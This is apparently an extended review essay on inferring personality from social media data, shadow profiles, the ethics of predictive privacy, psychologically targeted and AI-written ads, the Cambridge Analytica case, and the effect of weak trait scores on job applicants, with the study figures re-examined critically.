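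*Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) provides the best evidence that demographics don't fully explain the link between Likes and personality traits. Its 601 volunteers, all Italian Facebook users, answered a ten-item questionnaire in 2018 and shared ten years of Likes. Controlling for age, gender and education barely changed the correlations between Likes and traits. But nearly three quarters of the volunteers were women and four fifths were 30 or younger, so age and gender varied too little to distort the correlations much. The result may not hold in a mixed population.

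### Do the estimates hold over time?

In the Italian study, Marengo and Settanni mainly wanted to find out whether old Likes are still informative about a person. The volunteers had Liked 434,252 different pages, so the researchers replaced each page with its Facebook category, such as "Musician/band", and grouped the categories into 20 topics. They then correlated each topic with each trait, separately for each year.

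The links were weak but made sense. Over the ten years, extraverts Liked more pages about nightclubs (an average correlation of 0.12) and restaurants (0.10), and open people Liked more pages about theatre, festivals and the arts (0.11). Agreeableness and emotional stability had no notable link with any topic. Conscientious people Liked fewer pages about bands (−0.15) and video games (−0.14), but this may be largely because they Liked fewer pages of every kind and the topic scores were simple counts.

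The correlations of conscientiousness and openness with a person's total number of Likes are among the few findings in this field that have been replicated in another country and another decade. They were −0.15 and 0.10 in the replication, compared with −0.11 and 0.09 among the American volunteers.

Marengo and Settanni describe the links as remarkably stable, except mainly for openness, which was more strongly related to recent Likes than to old ones. But their test could detect only large changes. They compared every pair of years, 45 pairs for each topic, and set a strict threshold to account for the number of comparisons. If they used the usual form of the test, which treats the years as separate groups of people, two correlations had to differ by about 0.19 to count as different, so a correlation of 0.15 could have fallen to zero without being detected. The study does show that Likes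 from years earlier, some from when the volunteers were teenagers, were still weakly related to how they described themselves as adults.

Estimates from written posts seem fairly steady over shorter periods. Bleidorn and Hopwood report that scores from Park and colleagues' model were relatively stable from one six-month interval to the next. Hardly anyone else has checked this stability, although doing so requires only a second batch of posts from the same people and no new questionnaires.

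### Other platforms, languages and people

Models lose accuracy when applied outside the setting they were trained in. Novikov and colleagues describe an experiment by An and Levitan, who trained one model on Facebook posts and another on transcribed speech, then tested each on the other's type of text. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on one set of texts and from 0.61 to 0.53, not far above chance, on the other.

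Akrami and colleagues had a worse result. They trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated for personality, then tested it on two collections of texts whose writers had taken a questionnaire. R² was below zero for every trait, so the model's errors were larger than if it had given everybody the average score. Both the kind of text and the kind of label had changed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Anyone who buys a ready-made model and uses it on a different platform is in much the same position, but has no questionnaire scores to reveal the failure.

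There is little evidence from other languages. Siddique and Fung found that a model trained on two languages beat a single-language model on three of the five traits, but their labels were strangers' impressions, which are easier to predict. Panfilova and Turdakov trained neural networks on 753,252 posts and reposts by 1,358 users of VK, the largest Russian social network. The number of posts per month mattered most for extraversion and openness, two of the traits that went with frequent status updates among American Facebook users. Other cues were less transferable between countries. Posts about religion, for example, pushed the estimates for conscientiousness and agreeableness in different directions. There is no reason to expect a model that learned what religious posts indicate about Americans to be right about Russians.

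Few researchers have checked whether the estimates are less accurate for some people than for others. Gladstone and colleagues, who predicted personality from spending records, found that accuracy was lower for people in highly deprived areas but did not depend on age, salary or total spending.

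## Does withholding information prevent the inference?

A model can still produce a score for people who try to avoid profiling by refusing the questionnaire, leaving their profile blank and no longer posting, because it can use the blank fields and their friends' posts. But withholding information does make the score less accurate, and for personality it can make the score nearly worthless.

### Blank fields and privacy settings

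Ferwerda, Schedl and Tkalcic (2016), in *Personality Traits and the Relationship with (Non-)Disclosure Behavior on Facebook*, tried to predict personality from which profile items people disclosed or withheld, ignoring the items' content. They asked 100 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of 40 items they disclosed, from hometown to favourite restaurants, and gave them a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. They coded an item as 1 if the person disclosed it to any audience, because an app with permission could read it whatever the setting, and as 0 otherwise.

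The correlations the researchers list are between 0.17 and 0.25 in size. For example, open people gave their hometown less often (−0.25), and extraverts more often listed foods they liked (0.24). But of the 200 correlations between 40 items and five traits, the researchers marked 20 as significant at a lenient 10% threshold, and chance alone should produce about 20. At the usual 5% threshold, 11 were significant, and chance should produce 10.

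Their prediction model did no better. Its root-mean-square error ranged from 0.73 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness to 0.99 for extraversion, on a 1-to-5 scale. Ferwerda and colleagues note that this approaches the error of the Twitter model built on three public counts. Guessing the average score for everyone might have done as well, but neither study made that comparison.

A larger study used recorded settings. Quercia, Las Casas and colleagues, in *Facebook and Privacy* (2012), looked at what 1,313 American myPersonality users showed to everyone and what they showed only to friends, in eight profile fields such as religion and employer. Some fields are more sensitive than others, so they didn't simply count them. They modelled the probability that a user discloses a field as

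P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where β is the field's sensitivity, α is how sharply the field separates guarded users from forthcoming ones, and θ is the user's willingness to disclose. With α = 1, a user with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of disclosing a field with β = 0 and a 12% chance of disclosing one with β = 3. The computer works backwards from the fields people filled in to each person's θ.

Willingness to disclose correlated with openness at 0.14 for public information and 0.10 for information shared with friends. Knowing someone's public disclosure score would therefore reduce the error in estimating their openness by about 1%. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion states the opposite relationship, describing privacy-conscious users as more open.) The correlation with extraversion was 0.05, and those with the other three traits were even closer to zero. The researchers used a classifier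 to predict privacy habits from traits. It put 62% of users in the right group, no better than assuming that everyone belonged to the less cautious majority.

The third study, *Phishing, Personality Traits and Facebook* (Halevi, Lewis and Memon, 2013), surveyed 100 students at an engineering college, 83 of them men. Students higher in openness said they posted more kinds of personal data (correlation 0.31) and used looser privacy settings (0.25). Twelve men had no Facebook account, and they tended to be lower in openness (−0.30). If the researchers counted these men as posting nothing in the other calculations, that may explain part of the link between openness and disclosure.

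People high in openness left more fields blank in one study and showed more in the other two. A model that learned the relation between openness and disclosure from Ferwerda's volunteers would shift its estimates for Halevi's students in the wrong direction.

Halevi and colleagues also sent the students a fake email promising an Apple product to the first people who clicked. They report that 17% fell for it, although their breakdown by sex (14% of men and 53% of women) comes to about 21%. Among the 17 women, falling for the email correlated with neuroticism at 0.50, while no trait mattered among the men. With so few women, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.79. They also report that four measures of Facebook activity predicted which women fell for the email, with an R² of 0.20. With 17 people, four columns of random numbers would reach an R² of 0.25 on average,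 so the study gives no reason to think that a fraudster could identify victims from their Facebook activity.

*Personality disclosure on social network sites* (2017) avoided self-reports by collecting two months of Facebook data from 111 university students after a personality test. Students with low emotional stability blocked more apps and took part in more events. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and a study of 111 people could easily have missed effects as small as those in the 1,313-person sample.

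### How a model scores someone who says nothing

Suppose Ruth's brother decides that he wants no part in any of this. He never takes a test, and he stops posting. A company can still score him:

1. Ruth and 999 other volunteers take the questionnaire and share their accounts.
2. The computer fits the weights to the volunteers' data. Her brother contributed nothing to them, and his refusal doesn't change them.
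3. The company looks up what remains visible. He still has 1,000 followers, and he now posts zero times a week.
4. The invented formula from earlier gives 2.0 + 0.4 × 3 + 0 = 3.2 for extraversion. Before he went quiet, it gave 3.3.

His silence lowered his predicted extraversion by a tenth of a point, because quiet volunteers were slightly less extraverted than talkative ones. The prediction would be the same whether he was shy or was sociable but disliked being watched.

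If he also hides his follower count, the company can substitute the volunteers' average or fit another formula to whatever is still visible. Each thing he hides moves his estimate closer to the average for everyone. If he hides everything, his estimate is exactly that average, which the company could have calculated without any information about him. Withholding data therefore protects him only as much as the data were informative, and for personality they often weren't very informative.

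A user who withholds his own information can't by himself stop a company from having a formula for inferring personality. Kosinski and colleagues built their Likes model with data from 58,466 volunteers, which is fewer than 1 in 1,700 users on a platform with 100 million. The company could still build such a model if the other 99.9% refused to take part.

### What friends and contacts give away

Friends are a second source of information that a silent person doesn't control. *Birds of a Feather Do Flock Together*, a study of personality among friends and couples, summarises earlier findings that friends tend to be alike in age, education, religion and attitudes. A platform that knows these things about someone's friends can guess them about the person.

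Inference does not even require the person to have an account. When a member lets an app read their phone's address book, the platform receives the names and numbers of people who never joined. A shadow profile is information about a person built from data that other people supplied. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, call it "full" when the person has no account. To test the idea, they treated some users of Friendster, an early social network, as members and the rest as outsiders, assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the members had shared their contact lists, and had a model predict the outsiders' sexual orientation from those lists alone.

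David Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used the order in which people had actually joined Friendster instead of an artificial split. The data covered the site's first 20 million users, 3 million of whom had public information in their profiles, according to his slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*. He found that, at each stage of the site's growth, the data members had already given could predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. The predictions improved as the site grew and as more members shared their contacts.

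These two factors multiplied each other. If someone outside the network has 100 acquaintances, 10% of them have joined, and 10% of those members have uploaded their contacts, the site can see one link to the outsider. If both shares are 50%, it can see 25 links, and at 90% it can see 81. One friend's decision to upload an address book matters more when more of the outsider's other friends have joined.

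Later work extended the method to other kinds of information. Garcia, Goel and colleagues, in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, used the contacts of 1,017 Twitter users to predict where those users had lived before joining, far more accurately than a random baseline. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, deduced which non-members knew each other from the email contacts of members. In principle, that would let a platform estimate how densely a non-member's contacts are connected to one another, though this density is a weak indicator of personality. These studies concern what platforms could do, and Garcia does not claim that they are doing it, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

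The most quoted result about contacts comes from Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. They collected about 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. They then estimated a ceiling on how often any program, however good, could predict the next word a user would write. The estimate depends on repetition:

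h = N log₂ N / Σ Λ

N is the number of words in the user's posts. Λ is calculated at each word, and is the length of the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared before. A user who repeats long phrases has large Λs and a low h. The typical h was about 6.6 bits, the same uncertainty as choosing among 97 equally likely words (2^6.6). To measure what contacts reveal, the researchers looked for matching runs in the contacts' earlier posts instead of the user's own.

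The ceiling on accuracy averaged about 53% when predictions used only a user's own past posts. Posts from eight or nine contacts gave as high a ceiling without any of the user's own. Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to a large number of contacts and estimated a ceiling of 61% from contacts alone and 64% from contacts and the user's own posts. Since 61 is about 95% of 64, they concluded that a platform could keep 95% of its potential accuracy about someone who deletes their account.

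That 95% overstates how much friends reveal, because much of what makes a next word predictable is ordinary English. Strangers' posts alone gave a predictability ceiling of 51%. Contacts' posts raise it by about 10 points, and contacts' posts plus the user's own raise it by about 13, so friends supply roughly three quarters of the predictability specific to the user. The figures also describe people who were on Twitter and talking with these contacts. The researchers acknowledge that once someone leaves, their friends stop replying to them and the information becomes outdated.

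Garcia predicted attributes that friends visibly share, and Bagrow and colleagues predicted words, so neither tested personality. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017) came closer to doing so in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*. They took Twitter users who had announced their Myers-Briggs type and used the messages other people sent to those users to predict whether each was an extravert or an introvert. The model was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for calling everyone an introvert. For gender, the same method reached 79.8% against a baseline of 52%, since people address each other with gendered words such as "bro" and "ladies". A gain of 2.5 points on self-declared labels is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that the inference is accurate even for personality traits.

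One reason for the weak result may be that friends are not very alike in personality. Couples' scores on personality questionnaires are no more similar than strangers', according to Stillwell in the Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All*. When he and his colleagues estimated traits from Likes and status updates instead, both friends and couples were similar. They believe that questionnaires hide the similarity because people rate themselves against those around them, so a quiet person with very quiet friends feels outgoing. Another explanation is that friends Like the same pages and write about the same parties, which would make their estimates similar even if their traits were not. According to the abstract of *Friends’ Personality Similarity and Its Association With Friendship Well-Being* (2026), trait similarity among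 friends may still be less common than similarity in other psychological characteristics.

Even a weak resemblance adds up over many friends, though. Let s be the correlation between two friends' scores on a trait, and assume for simplicity that someone's friends resemble each other as much as they resemble that person. The average score of k friends then correlates with the person's own score at

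r = s√k / √(1 + (k − 1)s)

If s is 0.1, one friend's questionnaire score predicts the silent person's score with a correlation of 0.10, and twenty friends' scores together give 0.26. If the twenty friends' traits were instead estimated by a model with a correlation of 0.40, and its errors were unrelated to each other, the correlation would fall to 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 reduces the error in guessing the silent person's score by little more than 1%.

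### Is the inference a privacy violation?

Whether a company wrongs a person by estimating a trait they kept to themselves is a separate question from how well the estimate works, although the answers turn out to be connected. The case that it does has three premises:

1. People have a claim to decide who learns certain things about them, such as how prone they are to anxiety.
2. A model trained on other people's data can supply a stranger with such a fact about someone who never revealed it.
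3. Getting the fact this way overrides the person's decision just as reading their diary would.

Scoring the neuroticism of someone who hasn't disclosed it, without asking them, therefore violates their privacy. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls this kind of privacy "predictive privacy." On his account, it is violated when someone uses data about many other people to predict sensitive information about a person, without that person's knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect them. This makes privacy partly collective, because every volunteer who shares a questionnaire score makes it easier to score people who didn't.

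Users who Liked "Hello Kitty" did not agree to reveal the traits that went with it, because they could not have known what those traits were. The common defense that the data were public overlooks this. Nobody wrongs a limping man by concluding that his leg hurts, but he knows what a limp shows. However, judging profiling by whether people could have foreseen the inference has the awkward consequence that it becomes more acceptable as more companies do it and more people hear about it.

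The reply that the result is only a guess is harder to dismiss. The philosopher W. A. Parent argued in 1983 that you lose privacy when others gain personal knowledge about you that is not on the public record. A score only slightly better than a guess for any one person falls far short of knowledge. The second premise therefore looks false for most personality estimates, especially for people who have left few traces. It looks much more plausible for sexual orientation or political party, which Likes predict well.

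Even poor guesses expose people when a company makes enough of these guesses. If it selects the tenth of its users with the highest neuroticism estimates, that group will contain far more anxious people than a random tenth would, and the company doesn't need to know which members are anxious.

A trait that someone's friends already know can still be private from others. A woman whose flatmates know that she panics before exams, for example, has not told her insurer. In the Facebook settings that Quercia and colleagues analysed, people showed their employer to friends more readily than to the public (a sensitivity of 8.1 for friends and 9.9 for the public), and the same was true of their hometown (1.6 and 2.3).

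A user who accepted a platform's terms of service may have agreed to let it analyse her own posts, though few people would take that to include estimating their neuroticism. She could not agree on anyone else's behalf. The people in Garcia's audit had not joined the site, so they had not accepted its terms, and the Facebook friends whose data reached Cambridge Analytica had never installed the quiz that collected it.

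A deeper disagreement concerns the third premise. People judge each other's personalities all the time, and friends do it better than most models. Few people think a perceptive colleague violates someone's privacy by noticing that they are anxious. A critic of Mühlhoff can accept that secret scoring is bad and still argue that the wrong lies in what follows, such as a rejected application or a manipulative advertisement, which would be just as wrong if it were based on a colleague's hunch. A defender can answer that the colleague had to spend time with the person, who knew the colleague was there and could act accordingly, while a company can score a million strangers for a few thousand dollars without any of them noticing.

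Which side is right depends largely on how accurate the prediction is. An accurate prediction about something people have strong reasons to hide has the same effect as reading their diary. Big Five scores seldom come close to that, so the critic's description fits them better. The harm comes mostly from people who act on the scores as if they were facts.

### Can a false score violate privacy?

Under Parent's definition, a false inference can't violate privacy, because nobody can know something that isn't true. If a company wrongly labels a calm woman neurotic, her complaint is closer to one about slander.

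If only true inferences violate privacy, the result is strange when a company runs the same formula on many people. Suppose the formula puts 63 people in 100 in the correct half for extraversion. The company has then violated the privacy of those 63 and not of the other 37, although it treated all of them identically and can't say who is in which group. Mühlhoff's account avoids this because the violation depends on whether someone made the prediction and acted on it. But it seems natural to say that a burglar who opens an empty safe tried to steal, although he took nothing. In the same way, the company tried to find out something private about all 100 people and succeeded with some of them.

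A false score can still reduce a person's privacy in the ordinary sense, because correcting it can require her to disclose information about herself. Suppose an employer rejects the calm woman because of her neuroticism score and she learns the reason. To show that the score is wrong, she has to take a personality test or describe her mental health to a company she never meant to tell anything.

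## Do trait profiles make people easier to influence?

Weak trait estimates are more useful to advertisers and political campaigns than to employers, because advertisers and campaigns only need the estimates to be right on average across a group. Psychological targeting means choosing or writing a message to suit the recipient's estimated traits. Researchers have tested it on millions of people and still disagree about how much of the result is due to persuasion.

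### From a trait to a message

Suppose a travel company has extraversion estimates for a million customers. It selects the 100,000 with the highest scores and the 100,000 with the lowest, then makes two ads for the same hotel, one showing a crowded pool party and the other a book on an empty balcony. If extraverts book more often after seeing the party, and introverts after seeing the balcony, matching ads to personality seems to work.

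The company could do much the same without holding a score for anyone. Given data like myPersonality's, it can calculate the average extraversion of the people who Liked each page, choose the pages with the highest and lowest averages, and ask Facebook to show its ads to people interested in those pages. Facebook selects those people without giving the company their names.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used this second method. For extraversion, they considered only pages that had at least 400 followers in the data and audiences close to average on the other four traits. They used Likes of "Making People Laugh" to identify extraverts and Likes of "Stargate" to identify introverts. Facebook let advertisers combine pages only with "or", so the researchers could be sure only that each person had liked at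 least one of the chosen pages.

Sorting people by the pages they follow is imprecise. Followers of the extraverted pages averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, while followers of the introverted pages averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores vary as much within each audience as they do in general, about 71% of the "extraverted" audience is more extraverted than average, and about 58% of the "introverted" audience is less extraverted than average.

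The advertiser can learn who these people are when they click. Matz and colleagues point out that a company could show a link only to people whose interests suggest introversion. Anyone who clicked it would unknowingly reveal to the company that they are probably introverted.

### Three experiments on Facebook

The experiments reached about 3.7 million people. In the largest, a British beauty retailer advertised to women aged 18 to 40 for a week, using five ads designed for extraverts and five for introverts. The extraverted and introverted audiences each saw both kinds. In the second, ads for a crossword app went to Americans high or low in openness. The third experiment had a single audience, fans of games similar to the one being advertised. The researchers worked out that these fans leaned towards introversion, and compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one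 about winding down after a hard day.

The rates below follow from the researchers' counts and are per 100,000 people reached.

| Product | Action | Comparison ad | Matched ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Purchases | 9.8 (mismatched) | 15.1 |
| Crossword app | Installs | 507 (mismatched) | 661 |
| Puzzle game | Installs | 324 (company's usual) | 374 |

Matched ads brought the retailer 54% more purchases than ads designed for the opposite kind of person, which is where the study's widely quoted "up to 50%" comes from. Neither the retailer nor the crossword app ran a neutral ad, so the gap may partly reflect how badly mismatched ads do. In the game experiment, the gain over an ordinary ad was 15%, and some of that could come from better copywriting. Matz and colleagues say a further analysis shows that copywriting doesn't explain the whole gain.

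The gains were also uneven. Introverts bought from the retailer at a rate of 15.9 per 100,000 after a matched ad and 8.1 after a mismatched one. Extraverts bought at 14.4 after a matched ad and 11.4 after a mismatched one, a difference that could be chance. So most of the effect came from the introvert audience, which was barely introverted. People low in openness installed the crossword app more than twice as often after a matched ad, but people high in openness installed it slightly more often after a mismatched one.

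### Who was shown which ad?

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson replied in 2018, in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, that these studies were not randomised experiments. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which members see which ad, and it favours people it expects to respond. The people who saw the matched ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched one even before seeing the ads.

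Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers, 1% of whom buy the product whichever ad they see, and browsers, 0.1% of whom do. If Facebook shows the party ad to 800 shoppers and 200 browsers, there are 8.2 purchases on average. If it shows the balcony ad to 500 of each, there are 5.5. The party ad would appear to sell 49% more, although neither ad persuaded anyone.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because a general preference for one ad wouldn't be enough to produce those results. Facebook would have had to find better customers for the introverted ads among introverts and for the extraverted ads among extraverts. The retailer's result also held after controlling for age, and the crossword result held after controlling for age and gender.

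I don't think controlling for age and gender settles whether matching the ads caused the extra purchases, because those controls can't remove a difference in shopping habits, and Facebook's system uses far more than age and gender. The retailer's matched and mismatched ads had the same click rate, 0.33%, but 4.6% of people who clicked on a matched ad bought something, compared with 3.0% for a mismatched ad. Better-matched ads could attract more serious buyers, but the figures would look the same if the platform had steered matched ads towards likely buyers. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where the matched ad reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched ad reached 8,926.

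Later work supports the critics' broader point that ad platforms' tests mix the effect of an ad's content with the effect of who sees it. Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that platforms have little incentive to let outsiders separate the two. Their summary for researchers, *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), explains that the algorithm chooses viewers based on the ads' content, so the problem gets worse as the ads differ more, and psychological targeting requires ads that differ. A retailer may not care why a campaign sold more, but anyone studying whether personality makes people persuadable needs to separate these effects.

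### The Cambridge Analytica case

While these academics were studying small questions about products like shampoo, a political consultancy had already bought trait scores for millions of voters. The fullest account of the purchase is the complaint in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator.

Around the start of 2014, Alexander Nix, who ran both Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate SCL Elections, learned of the University of Cambridge research on Likes and personality. His staff approached the researchers and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university. Kogan already had a Facebook app, which was valuable because Facebook then let apps collect data about users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it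 gave existing apps another year. Kogan applied in May to keep the access for longer. Facebook refused but left his app running for the rest of the grace period.

In June 2014 Kogan's new company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL Elections to collect Facebook data in 11 states, calculate personality scores and match them to voter records. The work went as follows:

1. A survey firm recruited Americans over the summer and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts.
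2. Half of the participants at first refused to connect. The app then displayed a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". It collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead straight to their profiles.
3. It also collected the names, birthdates, locations and Likes of their friends, who had never seen the survey.
4. Kogan trained a model on the participants' answers and Likes, then ran it on the friends. He generally wanted at least ten Likes before he trusted a score.
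5. GSR matched the scores to voter records by name, date of birth and location, and sent them to SCL.

In January 2015 the deal grew to cover the other 39 states, and that spring GSR also handed over the data it had used to train the model. The two sides then failed to agree on further work. The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 app users and 50 to 65 million of their friends in the data. Facebook's worldwide estimate was up to 87 million people.

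No one in step 3 had disclosed their traits by taking the survey. For each person who took it, the app collected data on about 200 who hadn't.

Press reports in December 2015 led Facebook to demand that the companies delete the data, and Nix certified in April 2017 that SCL had done so. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, after the story became a scandal. The FTC later found unanimously that it had deceived Facebook users, and ordered it to delete the data. Nix and Kogan settled with the FTC. In July 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion in a separate case over its handling of user privacy. In Britain, Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, SCL Elections was fined £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Nix was barred from running a company for seven years.

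The best source on what the scores achieved is the final letter to Parliament from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020). Its investigators examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. They found that SCL had combined the Facebook material with voter files and consumer records, and had used standard, freely available software to predict partisanship and other attributes for about 30 million people. They suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine whether any particular campaign had used any particular piece of Kogan's data.

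In its letter, the ICO said the models had some success in predicting attributes of people whose data had been used to train them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, a problem that cross-validation is meant to detect. SCL's staff were privately sceptical and worried about their bosses' public claims. The company's marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

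Kogan's data also can't have swung the Brexit referendum, because what he passed to SCL covered American voters. The ICO found that the company had done some limited analysis of UK Independence Party membership data for the campaign group Leave.EU, but it found no Facebook data in that work. Yet academic papers still describe the company as part of the official Vote Leave campaign.

No regulator measured whether the ads changed any votes, and the evidence that might allow an estimate is hard to obtain. According to a House of Commons transcript, the US Senate's intelligence committee never obtained the company's communications, which the British authorities had seized. The British commissioner replied that the committee hadn't asked her office for them. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* states that these algorithms had "a powerful persuasion effect on voters", which goes well beyond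 what the investigations established.

### Messages written by AI

Cambridge Analytica needed people to write its ads, but a language model can now write a version for each type of person in seconds. Two teams published tests of such ads in early 2024.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, generated ads with prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants compared two ads on an 11-point scale, one written for each end of a trait, and then took a Big Five test. In a first group of 120 people, each standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a 0.40 standard deviation stronger preference for the extraverted ad. Among 471 new participants, the figure was 0.29. For openness it fell from 0.36 to 0.16, as often happens when a small study is repeated with more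 people. There was an effect for conscientiousness in both groups, but none for agreeableness in either. The team wrote no ads for neuroticism because a calm, reassuring message appeals to anxious and relaxed people alike.

Like the beauty campaign, these two experiments compared matched ads with mismatched ones. Matz and colleagues report that tailored messages were also more effective than non-personalised ones across the whole series, which had 1,788 participants.

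Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, turned to politics. They took ten real British political ads from Facebook, had a model estimate how well each would appeal to open people, and asked 440 participants, then 804 more, to rate them from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. They measured mismatch as

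mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

where z means the number of standard deviations from the average. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 in the first group and 0.08 in the second. Next they had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The effect shrank to 0.01 for GPT-3, which was not quite statistically significant, and 0.03 for ChatGPT. The machine-written versions therefore worked less well than choosing among ads that humans had already written, although both models are now very old.

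Simchon and colleagues call their effects small but argue that they become large at scale. In their simulation, perfectly matching ads to people's personalities persuades an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count a person as persuaded if their rating of the ad rises past 3, the middle of the scale, so a move from 2.9 to 3.1 is enough. The study did not test whether the ads changed anyone's vote. The researchers defend using ratings to measure persuasion by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, many people could like an ad without acting on it.

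Both teams also measured traits with questionnaires, while an advertiser working from Likes or posts would have only estimates. If those estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.40, as in the better studies, the 0.29 for extraversion would fall to about 0.12 (0.29 × 0.40).

Telling people how ads were written or targeted doesn't seem to make them much harder to influence. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that it had aimed them at particular personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed the ads' effect, though with about 150 people per condition the study could have missed a modest change. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a 2025 study of ads matched to openness, reached the conclusion in its title. Some of its participants had taken part in earlier studies of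 the same kind, so the researchers ran one experiment on people who hadn't.

### Is it personality, or knowing anything at all?

Campaigns have long tailored messages to age, sex, region and party, which are easier to get than personality and, as the Likes studies showed, much easier to infer. A fair test of tailoring to any of these, including personality, compares the tailored message with a good generic one.

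Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested whether tailoring makes political messages more persuasive in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). GPT-4 wrote messages for 8,587 people, either with or without their demographic and political details. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than the generic ones. They moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for the generic messages, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

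A 2025 experiment seems to point the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details such as age, education and party, its opponents had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to its side than people who debated a human. Without those details, it had no clear advantage over humans. But these results compare GPT-4 with humans, and a conversation gives the model a chance to use the details.

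The largest study suggests that personalisation has only a small effect, even in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation added less than a percentage point.

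These experiments mostly used demographic and political facts, so they don't rule out a special role for personality. Still, a noisy estimate of someone's openness seems unlikely to help a persuader more than knowing their actual political party.

### What a weak effect does at scale

How much a weak effect matters depends on the starting rate. The beauty retailer's mismatched ads sold to 9.8 of every 100,000 women reached, and matching the ads to personality added 5.3 buyers, or about one extra sale for every 19,000 women. That would be worthwhile for a retailer, since matched ads cost about £8 per sale and mismatched ones £10 to £16.

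There is no equivalent baseline for votes, so suppose that a decent generic ad changes the vote of one person in 1,000. A campaign that reaches a million people would then win 1,000 votes. Matching would add 150 votes if it improved that result by 15%, as in the puzzle-game experiment, or 540 if the improvement were 54%, as in the beauty campaign. Each convert shifts the margin by two votes, because the opponent loses one, so the 540 extra votes would shift it by 1,080.

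Scientific American notes that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election by about 77,000 votes. Those votes were spread over three states in which roughly 14 million people voted. On these assumptions, showing matched ads to all of those voters would have moved the combined margin by about 15,000 votes more than generic ads, a fifth of what she needed. Matched ads could change the result for a seat decided by a few hundred votes. They would have less effect if the other side used them too.

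The same article cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in which a reminder to vote had an effect of only 0.39% but still produced, by its account, 282,000 extra votes. The comparison supports targeting less than it seems to, because the reminders weren't matched to anyone's personality. They worked by reaching so many people, and partly through those people's friends. A campaign with that reach could also test twenty generic ads and run the best one. If Hackenburg and Margetts are right, that ad would probably do about as well as targeted ones.

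## What else can happen to people who are profiled?

An advertiser that misjudges someone's personality wastes one ad, but if an employer, insurer or border officer acts on the same mistaken score, the person it describes bears the consequences. Some of these uses are routine, some were announced but never carried out, and some are only concerns that researchers have raised.

### What a weak score does to job applicants

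Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, which estimates their conscientiousness from their posts and rejects the 200 with the lowest estimates. The estimates correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.35, the pooled figure for this trait. Call the estimate y and measure it in standard deviations from the average. If scores and estimates follow bell curves, the share of rejected applicants whose questionnaire score is above average is

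share = (1 / 0.2) × ∫ Φ(r·y / √(1 − r²)) φ(y) dy, for y from −∞ to −0.84

Here φ(y) is the height of the bell curve at y, Φ(x) is the proportion of the curve below x, and −0.84 is the point below which the lowest fifth falls. The Φ term is the chance that someone with estimate y is above average. With r = 0.35, the share is 0.30.

| How the company picks the 200 | Above average | Truly in the lowest fifth |
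|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 40 |
| With the model (r = 0.35) | 61 | 71 |
| With the questionnaire scores themselves | 0 | 200 |

So 61 of the 200 rejected applicants are more conscientious than average, and 129 people who do belong to the lowest fifth get through.

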